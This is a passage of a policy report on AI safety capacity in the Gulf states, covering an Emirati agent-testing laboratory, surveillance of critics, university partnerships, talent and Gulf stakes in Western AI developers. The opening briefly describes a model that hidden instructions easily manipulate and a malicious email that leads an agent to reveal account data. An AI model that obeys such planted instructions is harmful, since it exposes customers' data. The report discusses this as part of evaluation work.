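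This work is useful because K2-Horizon proved easy to manipulate with hidden instructions, and a bank should want to know that before it lets such a model read customers' email. But certifying a product is different from testing a frontier model. For a customer-service agent that runs on a very capable model, the laboratory can check whether a malicious email makes the agent reveal an account balance. A frontier tester would take the underlying model, without its refusal training, and measure how much it helps a novice to make a pathogen. The agent could pass the laboratory's test even if the underlying model were dangerous, or fail it even if the model were too weak to help with any weapon.

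In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute compares models with PhD-level experts on writing chemistry and biology protocols, and measures how well the models carry out tasks on their own. This testing requires specialists, human comparison groups and developers willing to share models early. The Emirati laboratory also tests "agent autonomy", but uses the term to mean the risks of an agent's tool use.

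Open Innovation AI's chief executive, Abed Benaichouche, expects the laboratory to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. At 100,000 a year, it would have to process about 400 every working day. Only automated checks can run at that speed, and they are good at finding known weaknesses but poor at discovering new dangers.

The commercial partners supply tools that the government would need years to build, but they also create a conflict of interest. Cisco and Open Innovation AI sell AI security products, and the laboratory uses both companies' products to test other developers' systems. A developer whose system fails a test has a reason to buy from the firms whose software found the fault. The laboratory may also miss faults that the software doesn't detect. The council could reduce both problems by publishing its pass marks and letting independent testers repeat a sample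 of the tests.

### The proposal for a safety institute

*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a policy brief from Dubai's Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, proposed a UAE AI safety institute ten months before the laboratory opened. The institute would research the security of advanced AI, develop ways of verifying that others keep their commitments, and coordinate with other countries. The brief presents the institute as a national priority because the Abu Dhabi campus will host American technology that the UAE has promised to protect.

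The case for an Emirati testing institute rests on three advantages: the country's skill in cybersecurity, its good relations with rival AI powers, and funding from MGX and G42. Each has a drawback. Cybersecurity experts can protect model weights, but they can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Relations with rival powers have narrowed since the US government made G42 choose between American and Chinese suppliers. And an institute that depended on G42's money would find it hard to fail a G42 model.

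The campus could be a better argument for access than any of these. As host, the UAE controls land, power and permits, so an Emirati institute could ask OpenAI for access to a new model before it runs in Abu Dhabi. The institute would still need people who know how to use that access.

No public record shows that the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar has founded a body that tests frontier models for severe risks. The Emirati laboratory comes closest to being one. Riyadh hosts the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, which operates under the auspices of UNESCO, but it works on ethics and policy. None of the three countries was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes.

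### National AI rules

All three states have published general principles of fairness, privacy and human oversight for AI. They also have binding laws on personal data, but each law leaves the state considerable freedom.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI guidance | Charter of principles (2024) | SDAIA's ethics principles (2023) | National Cyber Security Agency's guidelines (2024) |
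| Narrower AI measures | Dubai financial free zone's rule on autonomous systems (2023) | Draft law on data centres for foreign states and companies (2025) | Central bank's guideline for financial firms (2024) |
| Personal data law | 2021 | 2021, fully enforced since 2024 | 2016 |
| Freedom for the state | Government data and agencies fall outside the law | Public bodies need no consent for security purposes | Authorities may set aside some duties for national security |

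None of these measures requires developers to test for biological or cyber dangers, or penalizes them for breaking their own safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 does both in part. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If G42 ignored its framework, it would lose some reputation but would not break any Emirati AI law.

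### Surveillance and the prosecution of critics

G42 wrote its framework to stop criminals, terrorists and hostile states. It does not cover lawful customers, such as ministries, that use a model against the country's own residents. Developers can set such limits, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic restricts domestic surveillance. The omission matters in the Gulf because governments there have a record of spying on critics and jailing them, and because G42 sells to governments. Presight, a listed company that G42 controls, supplies policing software.

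Among the Gulf states, the UAE has the surveillance record most closely tied to the AI industry. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor with Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sells to governments. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts, and another court added fifteen years in 2024 in a mass trial of government critics. Officials said the defendants in that trial had run a terrorist organisation and received fair hearings.

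In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff working at DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi company, had helped the UAE hack activists and journalists. Three of them later paid about $1.7 million together to settle American criminal charges. Anwar Gargash, then a minister, said the country had to protect itself and did not target Americans or friendly states.

In December 2019 the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track its users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press found that G42 was the registered owner of the company behind the app. A co-founder of ToTok denied that it was a spying tool, and the Emirati telecoms regulator said the law forbade unlawful interception. The evidence is an intelligence assessment that outsiders can't check, but Apple and Google both removed the app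 from their stores.

Among the Gulf states, Saudi Arabia has punished online speech most severely. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut the term, and she left prison in 2025. In 2023 another court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts and videos. His sentence became 30 years in prison on appeal. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that he was ashamed of the death sentence and that the government was changing bad laws.

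Saudi surveillance extended beyond the kingdom. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and prosecutors said a Twitter colleague had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. In October 2018 Citizen Lab linked Pegasus spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada, to a Saudi operator. The next day Saudi agents killed his associate, the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, in Istanbul. In 2021 Saudi Arabia denied using such software to monitor calls.

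**Qatar**'s record is shorter. In 2021 it detained Malcolm Bidali, a Kenyan security guard who wrote anonymously about migrant workers' lives, held him in solitary confinement and fined him for spreading false news. The government said he had taken money from a foreign agent to spread disinformation. In 2022 a court gave life sentences to two lawyers who had opposed an election law. In 2020 Citizen Lab reported that operators it linked to Saudi Arabia and the UAE had hacked 36 phones belonging to staff at Al Jazeera, the Doha broadcaster.

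### Why the record affects safety promises

G42's highest marks from SaferAI were for anonymous staff reporting and outside audits, both of which depend on people being able to report unwelcome information.

If an employee found that G42 had hidden a failed test and the company ignored an internal report, the next step would be to go to a government whose national security adviser chairs the company. In California, an employee in that position could go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and Senate Bill 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks to them. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law sets a prison term of at least a year for spreading false news or reports that contradict official announcements. Read literally, it could apply to an engineer who publicly says that a product with the national certification mark is unsafe. Abu Dhabi's financial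 free zone adopted whistleblower rules in 2024, but federal criminal law applies there too.

The UAE's 2018 arrest of Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, is a precedent for visiting researchers and for auditors of AI data centres, who would ask more sensitive questions than he did. Hedges had interviewed people there about security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him within a week. Officials maintained that he was an intelligence officer, which he and the British government denied.

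Gulf governments seem to tolerate technical criticism of AI models. MBZUAI has published embarrassing failures of its own models, and there is no public case of a Gulf state prosecuting anyone for reporting an unsafe one. Governments might react differently to a finding that a ministry used a model to identify dissidents, but no one has tested this.

Auditors also lack protection elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers, including the American ones, a zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings. Where courts are independent, a tester can publish anyway and defend doing so. For Gulf models, the more practical safeguard is testing abroad. Anyone can test K2-Horizon abroad because its weights are public, and OpenAI can give British or American testers the same model that it runs in Abu Dhabi. HUMAIN would have to agree to let the current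 version of ALLaM run outside its own servers.

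## University partnerships and where safety researchers work

Few researchers in the Gulf have worked directly on frontier models. Gulf governments have tried to bring in that experience by paying foreign universities to run joint projects or open campuses, and by recruiting scientists from abroad. These efforts have made the region much stronger in AI research generally but have added less to safety research, which is a minor part of the agreements or missing from them.

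### How the partnerships work

In a joint research programme, professors at two universities share projects while keeping their own posts. A branch campus is a bigger commitment because a foreign university teaches and awards its own degrees in the Gulf, and the host pays. MBZUAI has opened laboratories in California and France, where it can hire people who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Where staff work | Length | Safety research |
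|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and MBZUAI | MBZUAI | Both universities | Five years from October 2025 | Not a core area |
| École Polytechnique and MBZUAI | Both | France and Abu Dhabi | Not announced | One of five listed subjects |
| MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models | MBZUAI | California, Paris and Abu Dhabi | Open-ended | One of four named teams |
| NYU Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government | Abu Dhabi | Open-ended | A little, mainly hacking tests |
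| Carnegie Mellon in Qatar | Qatar Foundation | Doha | Ten more years from 2025 | No dedicated programme known |
| KAUST's AI institute with Cisco | Not announced | Saudi Arabia | Not announced | None announced |

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and MBZUAI launched their programme in October 2025. It will fund several projects a year, each led by one person from each university and chosen by a joint committee (Park, 2025, *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*). The teams may publish their findings openly. Neither university announced a budget or said whether MIT's researchers would get time on MBZUAI's chips.

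A team can have the right to publish a method in a journal while someone else holds the patent. The UAE government owns the intellectual property that MBZUAI develops on campus, according to Semafor's *Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president says* (2026). The two universities have not explained how this ownership applies to work done in Massachusetts.

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT-MBZUAI Research Collaboration Program* lists scientific discovery, human thriving and the health of the planet as the programme's core areas. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI, MIT launch joint AI research programme* reports that early priorities include digital health, robotics and efficient computing, with a particular interest in AI models of human biology. "Human thriving" is broad enough to cover safety, but no safety project under the programme is publicly known.

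In May 2025, MBZUAI and École Polytechnique, a French engineering school near Paris, signed a research agreement covering language models, reasoning models, and uses of AI in biology, health and AI safety (MBZUAI (2025)). They had signed a memorandum in February and an exchange programme for students and researchers in April. They also plan to fund doctoral students at a Paris AI centre backed by MGX, according to Middle East AI News' *New partnership strengthens MBZUAI French research ties*. They have published no budget, so it is unclear how much of the work will go to safety.

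The best-documented joint work is on measuring a model's uncertainty. Éric Moulines, a professor at École Polytechnique, worked with MBZUAI researchers on conformal methods, which they plan to extend to language models. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice medical questions and a hospital will tolerate a 10% error rate. Researchers would run the model on 999 questions with known answers and score each correct answer by how badly the model rated it. They would sort the scores from best to worst and make the 900th the cut-off. For a new question, the system would offer every answer that scores no worse than the cut-off, and this set would contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

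The method works with any model, although a poor one will produce long lists of answers. The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the 999, so it fails when a user deliberately writes strange ones. The method is therefore useful for reliability but does little against misuse. Moulines is now a dean at MBZUAI, so this partnership has also moved a senior scientist's work towards Abu Dhabi.

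MBZUAI's own laboratories form the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops the K2 and Jais models. When the university opened a site in Sunnyvale, California, in May 2025, it said the institute had teams for model architecture, training methods, evaluation and "safety systems" (MBZUAI, 2025). It did not say how many people worked on each team.

Before it opened in 2009, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) signed five-year agreements with Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin, which helped it choose professors and design courses. Its recent AI ventures include an institute with Cisco and a centre for generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Middle East's Universities are Engineering a Talent Ecosystem*. Saudi sources gave American universities over $285 million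 in gifts and contracts in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Education, but that total covers every subject, not just AI.

### The branch campuses

Carnegie Mellon University, one of the leading American universities for computer science, has had a campus in Doha since 2004. In May 2025 it renewed its agreement with Qatar Foundation for ten years (Jahanian, *Renewing our commitment to CMU Qatar*, 2025). The foundation covers the campus's costs through annual budgets, and the university told Axios that it spends over 90% of the money in Qatar (*CMU leads in Trump's new foreign funding data*, 2026).

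Carnegie Mellon reported almost $1 billion in foreign funding for 2025, more than any other American university. If most of that is the renewed contract for its Qatar campus, Qatar Foundation has committed up to about $100 million a year. Very little of this is likely to pay for safety research, because the campus awards only undergraduate degrees, including one in AI, and doctoral students do much of the work in university AI laboratories.

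New York University (NYU) has a campus in Abu Dhabi with more than 370 standing, visiting and affiliated faculty and 11 doctoral fellowship programmes (NYU Abu Dhabi's *Facts and Figures*), in fields from literature to engineering. The campus's clearest contribution to AI safety is NYU CTF Bench, a hacking test that its researchers built with colleagues in New York.

### What the partners gain

MBZUAI students have full scholarships, and its professors don't have to compete for research grants, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. This funding gives researchers time, so a professor there could spend three years on a safety problem that interests no grant committee. But the same freedom lets professors ignore safety, as most of them do.

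Access to computing power could be valuable to academics elsewhere, who often struggle to get enough chips for large experiments. MBZUAI's suppliers may need US licences for the newest chips, but the university can rent computing time and share it with a partner abroad.

The best scientific reason for a partnership is to extend safety research to Arabic. The widely used WildGuard filter catches far fewer harmful answers in Arabic than in English, and Gulf universities have the native speakers and dialect knowledge to help close that gap. An American or French safety group would struggle to assemble such a team quickly. Yet Arabic safety is so far not among the announced subjects of either the MIT or the École Polytechnique agreement, even though it is the topic on which Gulf researchers have the most to offer.

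### The academic freedom dispute at NYU Abu Dhabi

The most serious dispute about academic freedom concerned speech about the war in Gaza. In October 2023 the Emirati interior ministry interrogated at least eight NYU Abu Dhabi staff after a teach-in and an attempt to organise a vigil, and held some of them overnight. In April 2024 officials ordered a Palestinian instructor to leave the country. A month later a student held up a kuffiyeh, a Palestinian scarf, at graduation and shouted "Free Palestine!" The authorities detained him outside and deported him a week later.

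These accounts come from Amnesty International's *New York University, UAE Authorities Quash Campus Freedom* (2024), which drew on interviews with staff, a student and one of the two people expelled. Amnesty also blamed the university, which had refused permission for at least five events, including a Palestinian poetry night. Faculty told Amnesty that the provost had warned staff they could be prosecuted under Emirati law for criticising NYU's leaders over arrests in New York. Amnesty knew of no such prosecution and concluded that the warning was meant to silence criticism.

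Martin Mbugua, NYU's spokesman in Abu Dhabi, told the student newspaper Washington Square News (2024) that the university has academic jurisdiction over the campus, but that its students and staff are not "immune from local laws" and NYU has no authority over any country's immigration or police decisions. NYU said it was guaranteed academic authority and still taught courses covering the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars blast NYU Abu Dhabi ‘crackdown’ on Palestinian support*.

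NYU had made a similar argument before. According to FIRE (2017), an American free-speech group, the UAE refused a visa in 2017 to Mohamad Bazzi, an NYU professor who was due to teach there, and Bazzi believed the reason was his religion. In *NYU Response to NYUAD Related Press Inquiry*, the university maintained that a host country's immigration policy does not define academic freedom.

The reply is accurate about who controls visas, but it concedes the critics' main point, that a guarantee covering the classroom protects teachers less when the state can remove them. It also doesn't address complaints about events the university itself cancelled. The United States has the same problem to some degree. Police arrested student protesters at NYU in New York, and from early 2025 the US government revoked visas and detained foreign students over pro-Palestinian speech. Several of those students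 challenged their detention in court, whereas Amnesty found that the instructor expelled from Abu Dhabi had no legal recourse.

None of these cases involved AI, and NYU researchers have published studies of AI hacking without trouble. The risk is greater for safety research that touches on politics. To test whether an Emirati model truthfully describes the 2024 mass trial of government critics, a team has to write prompts about the trial and publish the correct answers. Emirati law sets a minimum of 15 years in prison for damaging the president's reputation, so a foreign researcher in Abu Dhabi could reasonably leave such a study to a colleague in New York.

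### Dependence and technology transfer

A university that relies on one foreign sponsor may avoid upsetting that sponsor without being asked. *Higher Influence* (Mansour, 2026) examines contracts for the Doha campuses of Georgetown and Northwestern that a congressional committee had released. Mansour wrote the report for JINSA, a Washington advocacy group critical of Qatar. Qatar Foundation can end either arrangement on thirty days' notice, and it sits on joint boards that comment on budgets, courses and candidates for dean. The boards cannot make binding decisions, but Mansour argues that the universities know what their sponsor expects and act on it.

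That mechanism is plausible, but the contracts alone aren't enough to prove it. Evidence would have to come from decisions, such as a department dropping a well-qualified candidate after a board meeting. Alexander Cooley, a political scientist who studies foreign authoritarian influence, told Axios that critics should be precise about the channels of influence and avoid guilt by association.

Georgetown's contract makes Georgetown and the foundation joint owners of most intellectual property created in Doha, apart from traditional academic works. If Georgetown uses US federal money without following the approval procedure, the foundation gets joint ownership or, where American law forbids that, a free worldwide licence that it can pass to others. Texas A&M gave Qatar ownership of all intellectual property from its Doha campus, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Qatar owns all research done at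 Texas A&M’s Qatari campus* (2024).

Texas A&M's regents voted in February 2024 to close its Qatar campus by 2028. The university had received $76 million a year under an older contract (Fort Worth Business Press' *Texas university gets $76 million each year to operate in Qatar*). Universities as well as sponsors can therefore end these partnerships, and Qatar is now losing an engineering school that it spent two decades paying for.

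Transfer is not a problem for most safety research, because test sets and methods for detecting false answers are meant for other people to use. Software that finds new ways around a model's refusals is more sensitive, because a sponsor with a transferable licence could give it to a police force or company that the university would never have chosen. Mansour did not analyse Carnegie Mellon's Doha contract, and its terms may differ. A university that starts safety work in the Gulf should specify in the contract who may receive attack tools.

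### MBZUAI's staff, students and graduates

MBZUAI had 140 faculty in August 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). In seven years it has reached tenth in the world across AI and five related fields on CSRankings, which counts papers at selective conferences.

The 24 faculty who joined between January and August 2026 are a useful sample of the university's priorities. Nine work in biology, genetics or epidemiology. Two have research interests close to AI safety. Artem Shelmanov works on detecting when language models invent facts, and Divya Ramesh studies the accountability of algorithms. None of the 24 published profiles mentions alignment or tests for dangerous capabilities. Eleven of the 24 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting professors, and most of those keep a post abroad, so the total overstates how many people work in Abu Dhabi every day.

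MBZUAI's student body passed 700 in autumn 2025, with more than 47 nationalities, after the university admitted its first undergraduates (MBZUAI's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes 400 students* (2025)). The class of May 2026 had 140 graduates, including 30 Emiratis and 11 who earned doctorates. They joined 318 earlier alumni, for a total of about 458 (MBZUAI's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026)). Digital Watch probably confused graduates with current students when it reported more than 700 alumni.

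Nearly 80% of MBZUAI's graduates work in the UAE in their first year after graduating. The university's 2025 figure also included graduates who stayed for doctoral study, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, so the two figures are not quite comparable. At NYU Abu Dhabi, 62% of employed graduates from the class of 2023 stayed in the country.

These are high rates for universities with so many foreign students, but they cover only the start of a career. MBZUAI has not published how many graduates are still there after five years, when a researcher might be ready to lead a team. Doctoral graduates matter most for safety research, and eleven a year is a small number across all of AI. The employers MBZUAI named for the 2026 class include the national oil company, Presight, Meta and Tesla, but no organisation that works mainly on AI safety.

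### How much AI talent the Gulf trains itself

About 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated there, according to an AI workforce report that Just Security cites. The table shows that estimate beside each country's share of the world's AI talent in 2025, which comes from Gulf Today's *UAE among top 20 countries attracting AI talent globally* (2025). Multiplying the two roughly estimates how much home-trained talent each country has.

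| Country | AI talent educated there | Share of world AI talent | Home-trained share of world AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Singapore | Over 50% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| United States | Nearly 70% | 32.6% | 23% |
| Israel | Over 90% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The two sources may define AI talent differently, so only the large gaps mean much. Saudi Arabia seems to have at least as many home-trained AI workers as the UAE, although its total is smaller. It also leads the world in the share of its AI talent that specialises in security, privacy and cryptography, at 15%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. People with those skills could help protect model weights. (This 15% has no connection with the Emirati one.)

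A low home-trained share also shows that people want to come, so it is not in itself a failure. In 2025 the UAE gained 4.4 AI professionals for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, second only to Luxembourg, while the United States gained 1.22 and Britain 1.04, according to The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026). The United States still gained more people in total, about 30,000 against at most 4,400, because it has roughly 250 million LinkedIn members and the UAE has fewer than 10 million.

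### The war and recruitment

According to Just Security, relying on immigrants makes the UAE more exposed to war than Israel, whose home-trained workforce has eased its recruitment problems. An Emirati laboratory has few local replacements if its foreign staff leave.

The war emptied campuses. Carnegie Mellon's Doha campus, about 15 miles from the largest American base in the region, moved to remote teaching (Carnegie Mellon University). On 29 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened campuses linked to American universities after strikes on Iranian campuses (The New Arab, *Iran threatens to strike US universities in Middle East*, 2026). NYU then closed its Abu Dhabi campus and continued classes online (Adnkronos, *New York University closes Abu Dhabi campus after Tehran threats*, 2026). Georgetown's Doha campus taught remotely for the rest of the term (The Hoya, *GU Qatar to operate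 remotely through end of semester*, 2026). MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, said in April that some students had left for a few weeks and come back.

Student numbers recovered quickly. In September, Carnegie Mellon welcomed its largest incoming class in Doha, with more than 3,100 applicants for 140 places (The Peninsula, *CMU-Q convocation ceremony celebrates largest incoming class in campus history*, 2026). Emirati universities reported a surge in enrolment in October (Christou, *Universities in UAE enjoy enrolment surge amid decline in Gulf students*, 2026).

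Experienced staff are harder to track. The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026) reported that by May the UAE was studying tax and procedural changes to bring back professionals who had left, which suggests that the losses worried officials. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), published in June, reported that the UAE had attracted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers but that it was too early to see the war's effect. MBZUAI's 24 new faculty are weak evidence of recovery, since universities often agree such appointments many months ahead. Appointments made in 2027 will be better evidence.

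### What attracts safety researchers, and where they are

Researchers who study the most capable models need access to them above all, and no Gulf institution is publicly known to offer it. Next, they need colleagues and other employers nearby, because safety is a small field and they may want to change jobs.

The Gulf does better on pay and visas. Xing says his graduates earn very good salaries in more predictable jobs than those in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the UAE offers tax-free income and long-term residence. But the state can cancel that residence without explanation, as it did to the instructor at NYU Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI is more open than frontier companies about technical work, since it releases training data and saved versions of its models, but it is a worse place for research that criticises the government. The Gulf also had an advantage in physical safety until February 2026.

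Nobody publishes a regular count of safety researchers by country, but their main employers cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and METR is in Berkeley. Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, are in London.

AI talent as a whole follows the same pattern, but less sharply. In 2025 the United States had 32.6% of it, China 24.4% and Britain 5.0%, compared with 1.1% for the UAE and Saudi Arabia combined. The Gulf's share of people with frontier safety expertise is almost certainly far below 1%, because people gain that expertise mostly by working at or with the leading developers.

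### Does expertise follow compute?

People who train and test AI models don't need to be near the chips they use, although many Gulf plans assume that researchers will move to where the chips are. Only the engineers who run the cooling, power and networks have to be on site. A researcher in London can log in to a cluster in Abu Dhabi, submit a job that may run for hours or days, and read the results. A round trip through fibre takes at least 55 milliseconds from London, or about 130 from San Francisco. That delay is noticeable when typing but doesn't matter for a long experiment, because the chips need fast links to one another, not to the person using them.

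Moving the data is manageable. Sending all 21.6 terabytes of K2-Horizon's published training data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take under five hours. US export rules now restrict large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies, but still allow researchers in London or California to rent chips in the Gulf.

Similarly, in the United States, xAI built its main cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, but neither city has become a centre of AI safety research. The companies' researchers have stayed mostly in California. London became a centre of safety research without a giant cluster nearby.

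MBZUAI's decision to open a laboratory in Sunnyvale is the most telling evidence from the Gulf about where researchers want to work. The university cited access to the local "talent pool" as a reason. It opened the laboratory because too few researchers would move to Abu Dhabi, even though the university has state funding and G42 is building a 5 GW campus in the city.

Digital Watch's count of more than 188,000 AI chips in the UAE, second only to the United States, almost certainly includes planned chips, because the Abu Dhabi campus is not yet running. The count therefore likely exaggerates the mismatch between the country's compute and its talent, for which it ranked 16th.

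Expertise seems to follow money more than compute. MBZUAI rose to tenth place before the big data centres existed, by offering scholarships, salaries and freedom from grant applications. The Gulf could build a serious safety group the same way, with a few dozen well-paid researchers and a modest number of chips. It would also need to persuade a frontier developer to share models with them, which money alone may not achieve.

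Being near the hardware does help with a few subjects, such as detecting tampering with servers, verifying where chips are, and protecting model weights when a building loses power, because researchers can handle the equipment. Abu Dhabi would be a natural place for such work, especially after the attacks on the AWS sites.

The first large Gulf cluster should start running in 2027, which will allow a proper test of the claim that expertise follows compute. If the claim is right, OpenAI or another tenant would put a safety team in Abu Dhabi that can work with its unreleased models, and experienced people from places such as METR or the AI Security Institute would take full-time jobs there. MBZUAI's new faculty would include specialists in alignment and dangerous capabilities who live in the city, and most would still be there five years later.

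If the number of safety researchers working in Abu Dhabi rose only after the chips arrived, and rose more than in similarly well-funded places without them, the increase would be hard to explain by salaries. More visiting professorships, or more papers by people who used Abu Dhabi's chips from California, would not count toward that increase.

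## Gulf investment in Western AI companies

Gulf governments have found it much easier to buy shares in frontier AI developers than to attract their employees. Gulf funds own small stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Companies usually name the investors in a funding round without saying how much each paid, so the table gives the size of the whole round where an investor's contribution is unknown.

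| Developer | Gulf investor | Date and amount | Known votes or board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | October 2024, part of $6.6 billion; March 2026, part of $122 billion; November 2026, part of $11 billion | No board seat known |
| Anthropic | A Mubadala company | March 2024, $500 million, from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | Shares without votes |
| Anthropic | QIA | September 2025, part of $13 billion; February 2026, part of $30 billion | None known |
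| Anthropic | MGX | February 2026, co-led the $30 billion round | None known |
| xAI | QIA and MGX | December 2024, part of $6 billion; January 2026, part of $20 billion | None known |
| xAI | HUMAIN | February 2026, $3 billion | No board seat known |
| Mistral | None confirmed | MGX is a partner in a data-centre campus near Paris | Not applicable |

The table combines company statements with news reports. Its entry for the latest OpenAI purchase is based on *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters did not learn how much of the $11 billion came from MGX.

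SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and HUMAIN's xAI shares became SpaceX stock. The merger valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, so a $3 billion stake was roughly 0.2% of it.

MGX, which invests Abu Dhabi's money, also raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors this year, according to Dina (2026) in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Those investors will therefore receive some of the profit on its AI shares, but MGX still chooses what to buy.

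### Ties other than shares

The Gulf states also have commercial ties to the Western AI companies they invest in, and these ties can matter more day to day than a passive shareholding.

In a shared data-centre project, the Gulf partner builds the site and the AI developer rents it, as G42 and OpenAI plan for Stargate UAE. Cloud contracts can run in either direction. G42 agreed in 2024 to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, while AWS plans to rent out chips in Riyadh. National licences offer a chatbot to a whole population. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, which some outlets wrongly reported as a free paid subscription for every resident. HUMAIN and xAI announced a national rollout of Grok in Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

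The last kind of tie is between governments. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres while it was negotiating for chips, and MGX has carried out part of that promise. It was one of the first funders of OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States, and it runs a $30 billion infrastructure partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. Neither government has published a formula tying investment to chips, but the Commerce Department reportedly delayed licences over the UAE's pledges, which suggests that officials connected the two.

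### Microsoft and G42

The best-documented investment was by an American company in a Gulf one. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It also arranged for G42 to sell Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025, Microsoft said its spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 would total $15.2 billion.

In the assurance agreement that came with the investment, G42 promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI, and to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft told Reuters in 2024 that it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the agreement. Microsoft would therefore not have to sue the national security adviser's company in Emirati courts, and it could try to collect from G42's assets in other countries.

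This contract may matter more now than it did in 2024, because G42's licence conditions probably lapsed in July 2026, whereas a change in BIS's rules does not end the contract.

The weakness of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is that Microsoft enforces it while also being G42's shareholder, supplier and partner in selling cloud services. Microsoft would lose money by accusing G42 of a breach. The text is not public, and outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft has looked for breaches. Neither company has disclosed any arbitration, which could mean that G42 has complied or that Microsoft has been lenient.

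G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested in the company, so the investment rewarded a decision that G42 had made mainly because of the threat of losing American chips.

### OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi

On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three of them in detail. The fourth concerns energy.

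Under the first, the Abu Dhabi government is converting policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read. OpenAI's models then help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. This is a cautious design for a low-stakes task, but it protects applicants only if busy officials overrule the model when it is wrong.

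The second agreement brings in Mubadala and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to use AI for finding investments and assessing their risks. Under the third, which lasts five years, Inception42 and OpenAI will sell OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools and build products for large organisations.

The permit pilot runs on chips inside the UAE, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. The Abu Dhabi campus is not yet operating, so OpenAI must be using another Emirati data centre. The weights of at least one OpenAI model must therefore already be in the country. OpenAI has not said which model this is or how it protects the weights.

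#### The funding round

In early October, OpenAI was also in talks to raise money from Abu Dhabi's MGX and other Emirati funds, which together might invest up to $10 billion, and from BlackRock, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI aimed to raise $30 billion. A lead investor normally negotiates the price of a round, but OpenAI had no lead investor and presented a valuation of about $1.4 trillion as fixed.

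By the time of the Abu Dhabi signings, Lee was describing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Four days later, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it had initially sought. SoftBank and MGX took part. The total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited by 24/7 Wall St. in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

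Altman signed the agreements while OpenAI was asking the same emirate for money, though no public evidence shows that either depended on the other. Both sides would have had reasons to sign anyway, since OpenAI wants government customers and Abu Dhabi wants AI in its offices. Still, the roles overlap unusually closely. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX, which owns OpenAI shares. He also controls G42, which is building OpenAI's data centre and has a subsidiary that will sell OpenAI's models. Mubadala, a founding partner of MGX, is now an OpenAI customer too. OpenAI would have to consider the others before refusing any one of these organisations.

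### What influence the money buys

#### Votes

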